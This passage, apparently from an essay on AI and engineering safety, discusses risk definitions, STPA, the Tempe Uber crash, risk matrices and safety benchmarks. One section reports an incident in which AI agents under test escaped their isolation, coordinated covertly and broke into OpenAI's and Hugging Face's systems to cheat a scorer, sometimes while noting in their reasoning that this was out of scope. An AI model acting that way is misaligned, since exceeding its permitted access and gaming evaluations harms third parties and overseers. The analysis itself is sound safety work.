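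Her example is a self-driving car that needs to turn. The system requirement is to get into the correct lane. The safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts across traffic to reach its lane does what its designers intended but still endangers someone.

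Khlaaf worries that developers who treat "it does what we meant" as proof of safety will skip the risk assessment. A developer might answer that human values include not hurting people, so a fully aligned system would also be safe. Khlaaf responds that a complex system can do unforeseen harm even when its specification is well meant. The warehouse designers, for example, chose a fast stop to protect workers. Her argument is convincing against anyone who equates safety with the designers' intent, but weaker against a more ambitious idea of alignment, in which the robot would take account of the tall stack and brake gently. Someone would still have to do a risk assessment to check whether a real robot had reached that ideal.

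A simple reply to both Leveson and Khlaaf is that a bad specification is itself a failure. Engineers already list flawed specifications among the causes of systematic failure, and whoever wrote the half-second rule made a mistake. On this view, the crates fell because the design process failed, so the definition of safety as the absence of dangerous failure still holds.

The table shows what the reply changes.

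| | Nobody is hurt | Somebody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| The system meets its specification | The robot stops and its load stays put | The robot stops and its load topples |
| The system violates its specification | The robot halts for a shadow | The camera misses a worker |

Under this reply, the toppling load moves down a row, to join the missed worker. Any other accident in which a system met its specification would move too, so the top right cell would always be empty. "A system without dangerous failures is safe" would then be true by definition, because failure would be defined by harm.

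That makes the definition much less useful. An inspector would have to work out which behaviour was harmful before counting failures, when the list of failures was supposed to help identify harmful behaviour. People who disagreed about harm would also disagree about whether anything had failed. For example, a manager who considered the chemical plant's emissions tolerable would record no failures, even if a neighbour who considered them harmful recorded one every day.

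Designers can avoid some of this by writing limits on harm into the requirements before anyone uses the system. The warehouse might require that no part of a load leave the robot while a person is within 3 metres. A toppled stack would then count as a failure, and testers could look for it. This works only for harms that somebody has thought of, so engineers also need ways to find the others.

### How carmakers handle it

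Carmakers met this problem early, because a car can misjudge a scene while all its sensors and computers are working correctly. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards caused by a *functional insufficiency*, which is a weakness in the intended function or its implementation. The weakness may be in the specification, as when nobody has decided what the car should do about a person crossing between junctions, or in performance, as when a camera's range is too short in fog.

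A functional insufficiency causes no harm until a *triggering condition* occurs, such as the fog. Engineers therefore classify scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For a known hazardous scenario, they can improve the function, restrict where the car may drive, or make sure a person can take over, and then test the result. To find unknown hazardous scenarios, they drive varied routes and run many simulations. They can then address the scenarios they find in the same way as the known ones.

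In the warehouse example, the half-second rule would be an insufficiency of specification and the tall stack would be a triggering condition. The test in ISO 21448 is whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, so nobody would have to decide whether the robot "failed". In effect, the car industry has kept the idea of dangerous failure for malfunctions and adopted the risk definition for everything else. The drawback is that nobody can count the undiscovered scenarios, so the decision to release a car always rests partly on judgement.

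### System-Theoretic Process Analysis on the robot

Leveson developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a four-step method, to look for such hazards systematically. It treats accidents as control problems, in which someone or something gave a command that was unsafe in the circumstances, or a safe command had no effect. Khlaaf includes STPA among the techniques needed to analyse behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact.

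The analyst begins with the losses that people want to prevent, such as an injured worker, and works back to the hazards that could lead to them. For the warehouse, these include the robot moving within reach of a person, an unstable load within reach of a person, and a person trapped by a stationary robot. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, for example that a load must remain stable whenever someone is near. Because the analysis starts from the injury instead of the camera, it identifies the unstable load without the analyst yet needing to know why a load might become unstable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes the same point about lifeboats, which help regardless of why the ship sinks.

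The next step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The warehouse manager sets routes, speeds and load limits. A shift supervisor restarts the robot and can bypass the camera. The robot's software sends commands to the motors and brakes. Information travels the other way, as camera images, wheel speeds, alarms and reports of near misses. The diagram shows that no information about the height of the load reaches the software.

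The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "stop", the results might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Missing | The robot keeps moving towards a person |
| Given when it creates a hazard | A hard stop topples a tall stack, or the robot halts while pinning someone against a shelf |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The robot brakes only after it has reached the person |
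| Ended too soon or continued too long | The robot restarts while the person is still in the area |

Most of these rows resemble the wrong outputs that an analyst would list for FMEA, but the two hazardous stops do not. In both, the camera correctly reports a person who is present, so an analyst who looks only for wrong outputs has no reason to record them.

In the last step, the analyst asks what could cause each unsafe command. The software brakes too hard because its model of the warehouse includes the person and the robot's speed but not the load. The manager may have allowed taller stacks to meet a delivery target. Workers may have been straightening wobbly crates without reporting them. The analyst also considers safe commands that have no effect, such as a command to brake gently on a wet floor.

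These explanations lead to changes in the design. If the robot must stop within half a second without decelerating at more than 1.96 metres per second squared, it can travel at no more than 0.98 metres per second with this stack. The manager therefore has to accept slower deliveries or shorter stacks. Freeing a pinned worker requires the robot to move while someone is in its area, which the original rule forbids. Leveson describes the same kind of conflict on trains, where the doors must stay shut unless the train is at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency.

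STPA does not produce a probability, so it cannot show whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It also depends on the people who use it, and a team that forgot about loads in the first step might never find the toppling crates. *Safety* points out that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards. Leveson considers FMEA inappropriate for safety analysis. That goes too far for a warehouse where a dead image sensor can get someone hurt, although FMEA would not have found the toppling crates.

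### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

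The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between unknown object and vehicle, and later classified her as a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. It identified her as fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's designers had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could act. After that second, the software sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown, but the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

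| What happened | Failure or design? |
|---|---|
| The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian | A failure, if the requirement was to label people correctly |
| It discarded her track at each change of label | As designed |
| It suppressed braking for one second | As designed |
| It did not brake hard once its permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision | As designed |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | As designed |
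| The operator was looking down, not at the road | A failure to do what her job required |

The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Even its wrong labels are hard to classify as failures, because the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Under ISO 21448, whose first version appeared the following year, that omission was a functional insufficiency and such a crossing was the triggering condition.

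The limits on braking mattered a great deal. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 times gravity on that road, which would stop it from 43 miles per hour in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but far more slowly. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its own system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

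Uber's engineers suppressed the braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but gave her no alert when the suppression began. An analyst using STPA would probably have noticed the missing alert when drawing the flow of information between the car and its operator.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. So a human failure helps to explain this death, although no part of the machine had broken. A list of failures that included the operator's would have shown how much the design depended on her. The NTSB also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little about *automation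 complacency*, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The case of OpenAI's agents is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as *agents*, carrying out long series of actions on computers with little human direction. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation, shared information on an improvised message board, and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test.

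METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also sent investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to form their own view of what the agents had done. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI chose which dates counted as part of the incident, so the investigation was less independent on that point.

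If a failure is a loss of ability, the agents did not fail, since they showed more ability than OpenAI had prepared for. IEC's broader definition fits better, but whether it counts their behavior as a failure depends on which requirement the analyst chooses.

The isolation had a clear function, to keep the agents away from the internet, and it failed. Because the isolation was there to protect others, this was a dangerous failure in the ordinary engineering sense. The failure was also systematic, since the agents exploited flaws in the software.

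It is less clear whether the agents themselves failed. Their stated task was to solve the test problems, and OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded increasingly complex cheating. The whole episode was a failure if the requirement was what OpenAI intended, but an engineer who took the training score as the requirement could argue that the agents were doing what their training had encouraged. The first reading is more reasonable, because some agents wrote in their logged reasoning that the attack was probably outside the intended scope, and some refused to take part. The attack didn't improve the agents' score, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program lacked the check that many of them were trying to defeat.

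Khlaaf warns that a system can do what its designers intended and still cause harm. These agents instead caused harm by departing from their designers' intent. Alignment and safety can therefore differ, even though misalignment is dangerous. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

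Other causes were safeguards that were not in use and so could not fail, like Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards from its public products to this test. When it later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure on the same kind of task, the rate was more than a hundred times lower with the ChatGPT software and instructions in place. OpenAI was also not running its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

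The test also encouraged the agents to go further. Its 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. In engineering terms, the test lacked a safe state for an agent that could not succeed. OpenAI now wants to reward models for reporting that a task is impossible or for stopping safely.

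### When the user does the harm

A swindler may ask a chatbot for a persuasive letter to pensioners and get one. The chatbot has followed its instructions, nobody has tampered with it, and the harm comes from the person who sends the letter. A definition of safety based on failure covers this case only if the developer required the chatbot to refuse such requests, which makes the letter a dangerous failure of the filter. If the swindler instead asks separately for a polite greeting, a paragraph about pensions and a reminder to reply quickly, each answer may be harmless and the filter may have worked correctly every time.

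Traditional safety engineering doesn't handle deliberate harm well. Leveson defines an accident as an event involving an "unplanned and unacceptable loss", which excludes a loss the swindler planned. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on an assistance system, but excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. Khlaaf treats harm that a system does to its surroundings as a safety problem, and harm that hostile people do to the system as a security problem. Putting stickers on a stop sign so that a car reads it as a speed limit is a security problem because it attacks the system. The swindler uses the system as it is to harm a third person, so this case fits neither category neatly.

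Khlaaf proposes treating a threat as one kind of hazard and including it in a wider safety assessment. This seems right for general-purpose models, whose developers can hardly ignore how people will use them. She also objects to how AI developers use the term *red teaming*. In computer security, the term means staging an attack to see how well an organisation detects and resists it. AI developers often use it for trying prompts until a model produces something harmful, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing.

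Deliberate misuse also changes what a failure rate means. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests. Someone who asks once has a 1 per cent chance of an answer. Someone who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one answer, if the attempts are independent. A determined swindler is in effect searching for a wording that the filter misses, whereas a worker who walks into the robot's area is not searching for the one posture that the camera misses.

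### Safety as the ability to succeed

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel uses *Safety-I* for the traditional aim of having as few things as possible go wrong, and *Safety-II* for the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. In his view, the same everyday adjustments explain both success and accidents, so investigators should study ordinary work as well as the rare accidents.

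The warehouse example shows the appeal of Hollnagel's view. No specification mentions the workers who quietly straighten wobbly crates, yet they may be the reason nobody has been hurt. A manager who studied only accidents would have none to examine, and might forbid the straightening to save time. Leveson's account of operators who prevent accidents by ignoring a procedure also supports Hollnagel's view.

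Leveson is nevertheless one of Safety-II's sharpest critics. Her *Safety III* (2020) argues that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I has "very little or no resemblance" to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. If she is right, his account of the field is seriously wrong, but studying successful work could still be useful. Leveson and supporters of Safety-II disagree more deeply about who should make a system safe. According to the Surfing Complexity blog post *safe by design* (2020), Leveson thinks designers should build in controls that eliminate or reduce hazards, and that an accident always points to an error in the design. Supporters of Safety-II expect designers to miss things, so they rely more on people who can adapt.

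A high success rate is also weak evidence of safety when the rare exception is a disaster. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The first officer, who was supposed to check them, had returned to the wheelhouse early to stay on schedule. *Engineering a Safer World* recounts that returning early was common practice, and that a sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its doors open.

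Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time her car was moving that evening. On her previous lap, she had looked away for 26.5 seconds at a stretch on the same road without incident.

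## Working out risk from the rate of dangerous failures

Many dangerous failures hurt nobody. To turn their rate into a risk, an analyst combines it with three other quantities:

risk = demands × probability of dangerous failure per demand × probability that the failure leads to harm × severity of the harm

A *demand* is an occasion on which the safety function has to act, such as a person entering the warehouse robot's area. In the warehouse example, people enter each robot's area 200 times a year, the safety function misses 1 entry in 1,000, and 1 miss in 10 causes an injury. That gives 200 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.02 injuries per robot a year, or 20 a year for a company with 1,000 robots.

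The company can add up injuries of different severity by measuring them all in one unit, such as lost working days. If 19 of those 20 injuries are bruises that each lead to 2 lost days and the other is a crushed leg that leads to 300, the risk from missed people is 19 × 2 + 300 = 338 lost working days a year. Lost days are, however, a crude measure of a crushed leg.

The analyst repeats the calculation for each failure mode and adds the results. Suppose the stop signal also comes late on 1 entry in 500, and 1 late stop in 50 injures someone. Late stops then cause 200 × 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.008 injuries per robot per year. They are twice as common as misses but cause less than half as many injuries.

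The table also needs a row for crates that topple when the robot stops as specified, even though nothing has failed. If the robot is carrying a tall stack on 1 entry in 50, the stack always topples, and it hits the person 1 time in 100, this adds about 200 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.04 injuries, more than the two failure modes combined.

### When risk follows the failure rate

Risk is proportional to the failure rate when the number of demands, the chance that a failure hurts someone, and the mix of severities all stay fixed. Halving the rate at which a camera misses people then halves the injuries those misses cause. With several failure modes, total risk falls in proportion only if every rate falls by the same fraction. Halving the misses but not the late stops would reduce injuries from 0.028 to 0.018 per robot, a fall of 36 per cent.

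These conditions are reasonable for comparing two cameras in the same warehouse in the same month, but less so over several years, because a better camera can change how many robots a company buys and how people behave around them.

### How risk can rise while the failure rate falls

Suppose the company installs a camera that misses 1 person in 2,000, half the previous rate, and expands from 1,000 robots to 3,000. It should expect 3,000 × 200 × 0.0005 × 0.1 = 30 injuries a year instead of 20, because the number of robots has tripled while the miss rate has only halved.

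Someone who works beside one robot is safer than before, since that robot now causes 0.01 injuries a year instead of 0.02, but the company's insurer has more claims to pay because there are more robots. Anyone who claims that the new camera "halves the risk" should therefore say whose risk they mean. Whether the warehouses are safer overall also depends on what the extra robots replaced. If they replaced forklift trucks that injured 50 people a year, the expansion has made the warehouses safer.

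The failure rate can also fall sharply without much effect on risk, because some failures are much more severe than others. Suppose a bank's chatbot makes 101 mistakes in a month, of which 100 cost a customer £1 each and one costs a customer £1,000. The total loss is £1,100. Engineers who eliminate 90 of the small mistakes cut the number of failures by 89 per cent but the loss by only 8 per cent. Eliminating the one large mistake would cut failures by 1 per cent and the loss by 91 per cent.

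Engineers have good reason to fix the small mistakes first, because they have 100 examples to learn from. But the failure count would then fall much more than the risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh count only losses above some threshold as harm. If the bank did the same and set the threshold at £100, those 90 repairs would not have reduced the risk at all.

People may also take more risks because they trust a system. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it when it gets too close to the vehicle ahead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, studied 40 drivers from the Boston area for four weeks in cars with the system. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) reports that the drivers were 24 per cent more likely to exceed the speed limit on limited-access highways with the system on. *Study links adaptive cruise control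 to increased crash risk*, a news report in The Hill, gives the underlying rates of speeding as 95 per cent of the time with the system on and 77 per cent without it.

In zones with a 55 mph limit, speeding drivers exceeded it by about 1 mph more with the system on. Using a common formula for crash outcomes, IIHS calculated that the extra speed raised the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 per cent. If that increase multiplies the system's other effects, it would cancel the benefit of a system that otherwise cut fatal crashes by 9 per cent (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1), even if the system failed no more often.

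The 10 per cent rise in deaths is an estimate, because the researchers analysed no real crashes. They also left out the system's benefits, such as longer following distances, and insurance data suggest that the system may reduce crashes overall. Trust may explain only part of the speeding. In both cars, drivers could raise the set speed by 5 mph by pressing a button, and they may have switched the system on mostly where the road was clear. The study is good evidence that drivers behave differently with the system on, but weak evidence of its effect on deaths.

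The warehouse calculation shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose workers trust the new camera so much that they enter each robot's area 400 times a year and stop watching the robot, so that 1 miss in 5 injures someone. Each robot then causes 400 × 0.0005 × 0.2 = 0.04 injuries a year. That is twice as many as with the old camera, even though the new one misses people half as often.

### What an average hides

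Suppose the company can choose between two cameras. Camera A is known to miss 1 person in 10,000. Camera B probably misses nobody, but it has a 1 per cent chance of having a flaw that makes it miss 1 person in 100. B's average miss rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the same as A's.

With 1,000 robots and 200,000 entries a year, the company should expect about 20 misses and 2 injuries every year with camera A. With camera B, it has a 99 per cent chance of no injuries and a 1 per cent chance of about 200. The expected number is again 2, so an analyst who considers only expected harm has no reason to prefer either camera.

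The injuries from B would occur in clusters because every robot runs the same detector. The flaw is systematic, so replacing one copy of the detector with another does not help.

The number of injuries depends heavily on how quickly the company notices the flaw. The fleet has about 550 entries a day, so a camera that missed 1 person in 100 would cause an injury roughly every two days. A manager who investigated the first few injuries and stopped the robots could prevent most of the 200 injuries. A flaw with a sudden trigger would leave less time to respond. If every warehouse handed out new jackets on the same morning, and the camera couldn't detect anyone wearing one, about 55 people would be injured that day.

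There is still a case for choosing B, because the doubt about it is epistemic uncertainty, which the company can reduce by looking for the flaw before buying. If the flaw exists, a few thousand test entries would almost certainly reveal it, and one correction could then repair the whole fleet. Testing A would only confirm that it misses people. B is the better choice for a company that will test it and can stop its robots quickly, but not for one that will do neither.

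An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose 1 entry in 100 is by a cleaner in dark overalls, and the original camera misses 1 in 20 of these cleaners but only about 1 in 2,000 other people. Its overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000, although a cleaner is about 100 times as likely as anyone else to be missed. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest that the risk to a protected group, defined for example by race or gender, should be at most 5/4 of the risk to others. They take this limit from the "four-fifths" rule used to study discrimination. Cleaners are not a protected group, but the camera would fail the same test if it were applied to them. The test only compares groups with each other, so a camera that was equally dangerous to everyone would pass, however high the risk.

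### Probability–severity matrices

Analysts who lack exact figures often use a *risk matrix*, a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. They place each hazard in a cell, and the cell's label or colour shows how urgent it is. For example, one hazard Khlaaf rates is a language model producing biased text that harms some groups more than others. She rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional". She explains that analysts rate hazards because it is often unclear how individual failures relate to accidents.

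A small matrix is enough to show what can go wrong:

| Chance in a year | 1 to 10 people hurt | 10 to 100 people hurt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | Medium | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium |

A hazard with a 9 per cent chance of hurting 90 people is rated "medium", and its expected harm is 0.09 × 90 = 8.1 people a year. A hazard with an 11 per cent chance of hurting 11 people is rated "high", but its expected harm is only about 1.2 people a year. A manager who dealt with the "high" hazard first would be putting off the one with nearly seven times the expected harm.

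A single cell can also cover very different risks. The "high" cell covers anything from 1 to 100 people expected to be hurt a year. Khlaaf's "occasional" band alone covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so one hazard in it can be almost 100 times as likely as another.

Analysts can change a hazard's rating by dividing it into parts. A 20 per cent chance that the camera will miss people and 5 will be hurt is rated "medium". The team could replace this row with four rows, for people who are crouching, lying down, half hidden or wearing dark clothes, each with a 5 per cent chance. All four would be rated "low", although the camera would be no safer.

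Engineers in other industries have the same difficulties. *Risk management*, an article in the petroleum-engineering journal JPT, examined 30 papers that both used risk matrices and presented them as good practice. It lists known faults of the matrices, including range compression, in which one cell covers very different risks, and centering bias, a tendency to avoid the extreme categories.

It is also unclear how well people understand these grids. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised online experiments in which 2,699 participants answered questions about invented flood risks after seeing either a short text or one of several matrix designs. The matrices did not always help people more than the text. The likelihood bands came from the UK's National Risk Register, where each band is about five times as likely as the one below.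 Participants understood the matrix better when such an axis was labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The participants were members of the public, so professional risk managers might do better. But Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which only 56 per cent of ecologists correctly read graphs with logarithmic axes, compared with 93 per cent for ordinary ones.

A matrix is still useful for starting a discussion and finding hazards that nobody has rated. But analysts who can multiply probability by severity should not use the matrix to decide which hazard to deal with first. If they have chosen numerical bands for both, they can already multiply the two lower ends and the two upper ends to get a range of risk for each hazard, which shows how uncertain the comparison is.

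### What AI safety benchmarks measure

Developers often assess a language model with a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions that lets them compare models. A typical safety benchmark measures how many harmful requests a model refuses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to find out how well they measure risk.

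The researchers searched conference papers and preprints for keywords such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "red teaming", and kept papers that introduced a safety benchmark. They classified each benchmark by the risks it covers, how it measures them and how it connects its scores to the real world. A second researcher checked each classification. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. The sample was not random, and they ask readers to treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

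They found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks, or 79 per cent, rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Most benchmarks therefore estimate only one part of the risk chain, the probability of failure per demand.

A benchmark's designers could reasonably say that they cannot know how many people will use a model or what those people will do with its answers. This justifies publishing only a failure rate, but not calling it a measure of risk. The company that puts the model into a product has to supply the missing quantities.

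Yu and colleagues propose a first step, which is to multiply the failure rate by how common such requests are:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The shares come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged several kinds of content.

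The main table in the August 2026 version of the paper contains an error. It gives 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content, but the formula and the refusal rates in those rows give about 0.0015 and 0.009. An appendix reveals the cause. The main table swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results but leaves their shares of requests in place. With the appendix's refusal rates, the results are:

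| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Unrefused per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 0.951 | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence | 0.848 | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The error makes violence look about ten times as common as sexual content among the unrefused requests, when the reverse is true. The corrected table supports the paper's argument better. The model's failure rate is about 9 times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but there are about 1,000 times as many unrefused requests for sexual content, mostly because people ask for it much more often.

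The formula does not include severity, so a developer can't conclude from it that sexual content is the most urgent problem. An explicit story written for an adult may harm nobody, while an answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. Self-harm is the greater risk if an unrefused request about it is, on average, more than about 1,000 times as harmful as one for sexual content. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that twice the failures may cause far more than twice the harm.

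The multiplication also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. Real users may word their requests more subtly, or more innocently, than the people and models that write test prompts. The categories do not match exactly, because the refusal rate covers violence and extremism while the WildChat share covers only violence.

Claude 3 Haiku is now an old model, so these figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current systems. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a newer version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, which would make the calibrated frequency zero in every category. Filters had blocked all the test prompts before they reached either model, so the score does not measure what the models would have done with a prompt that got past, or how many harmless requests the same filters would block.

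Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89 overall, and this score does reflect its own behaviour. The average includes 1.00 for fraud, 0.42 for advice in heavily regulated industries and 0.21 for automated decision-making. A company that wanted the model to help assess loan applications would learn little from the overall score.

### From a benchmark score to a loss

Yu and colleagues also give a longer calculation, which estimates the yearly cost of copyright claims against a chatbot with 1,000 daily users. They present it only as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

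| Quantity | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 3.65 million | 1,000 users making 10 requests a day |
| Share that are relevant attacks | 1% | Known *jailbreaks*, prompts written to defeat safeguards, in WildChat |
| Failure rate | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo on copyright requests in HarmBench, another benchmark |
| Chance that a failure leads to a claim | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
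| Cost of a claim | $31,591 | Typical award in 202 US cases |

Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year, which the researchers round to $10,000. Writing out the steps makes the weak ones easy to find. The 1 per cent covers all jailbreaks because nobody has a reliable figure for copyright jailbreaks alone. The 0.2 per cent is the chance that a takedown notice leads to a lawsuit, so using it here assumes that every infringing answer would draw a notice, but copyright owners would probably never see most of them.

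The $31,591 cost of a claim is too low for calculating expected loss. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the median award, whereas expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards can raise a great deal. The paper's figures suggest that the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If they do, their ordinary average is about $400,000, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000 a year than $14,000. The rare £1,000 mistake in the bank example raises the average in the same way, but by less.

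Some system-safety researchers object to the whole approach. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe, who argues that AI failures emerge from interactions between people, organisations and software, so multiplying the failure rates of separate parts can give false assurance. They respond that the same is true of nuclear plants and aircraft, where engineers use probabilities to compare orders of magnitude and find the main sources of risk, then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis. This is a fair defence of using the chain to set priorities, but it does not answer Dobbe's concern that a calculation can omit an important interaction, as the warehouse calculation would if nobody had thought of the toppling crates.

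The approach is most useful when the differences are large. In another example, Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to US teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5 per cent of the time. The researchers weighted the results by how many teenagers each chatbot reaches, how common the problem is, how serious each scenario is and how far each response fell short. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model as for the Anthropic model.

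That difference comes from how many teenagers are assumed to use each system. The researchers assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59 per cent of the teenagers who seek such advice from AI, and Claude 3 per cent, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Since the burden was only 14 times as high, the OpenAI model's responses were on average slightly less harmful per conversation. The estimate does not count teenagers who were actually harmed, and it depends on an assumed number of conversations a month and on an AI evaluator that agreed exactly with experts on 77 per cent of 30 sampled judgements.

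A parent choosing between the two chatbots should compare the harm per conversation, which gives little reason to avoid the OpenAI model. A health official who has time to press only one company to improve its chatbot's responses should start with OpenAI, because the same improvement would reach about 20 times as many teenagers there.

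## How standards and laws set the tolerable level of risk

The warehouse robot injures 0.02 people a year through missed detections, but no calculation can show whether that is tolerable, so someone has to choose a limit. IEC 61508, as quoted by Fowler, defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The standard gives no figure, so engineers have to take one from a law, a regulator, an industry standard or their own company's policy. The standard also leaves them to decide which safety integrity level a function needs and how to work that out.

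### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. If a warehouse manager aims to move 500 pallets a day, the chance of moving only 450 is a risk, and so is the chance of moving 550. A safety engineer would call either one a risk only if someone could get hurt.

The two meanings can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose needless stops cost the company £200,000 a year in late deliveries, while injuries cost it £50,000 in compensation. If the company has only financial objectives, needless stops are the greater risk, and the obvious remedy is to make the camera less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more people. The company avoids this outcome only if preventing injuries is one of its objectives.

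ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the ISO 31000 approach to AI. It lists safety among the objectives that organisations may want to consider. Failure is one of several possible sources of risk, and the organisation sets its own criteria for how much risk to accept.

A company can therefore follow ISO 31000 faithfully without having shown that its robot is safe. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf warns that people often confuse *risk management*, a continuous process for handling all of an organisation's risks, with *risk assessment*, which identifies and evaluates the risks of a particular system. A buyer who wants to know the robot's risks needs a risk assessment.

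### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework treats safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include security, privacy and fairness. NIST takes its definition of safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness. By that definition, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

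This definition is closer to safety as an absence than to freedom from intolerable risk, because it includes no probability or accepted level of risk. It also doesn't depend on failure, so a robot that topples its load onto a worker is unsafe even if every part meets its specification. Read strictly, the definition would count almost no moving robot as safe. The result depends heavily on the "defined conditions", since a company could define them to exclude tall stacks and then call the robot safe.

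The framework covers failure under reliability, which the same vocabulary defines as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST lists reliability separately from safety, much as Leveson recommends. It measures risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, but leaves organisations to decide how much risk is tolerable, within the law and the norms of their industry. NIST does advise them to stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring.

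### The EU AI Act

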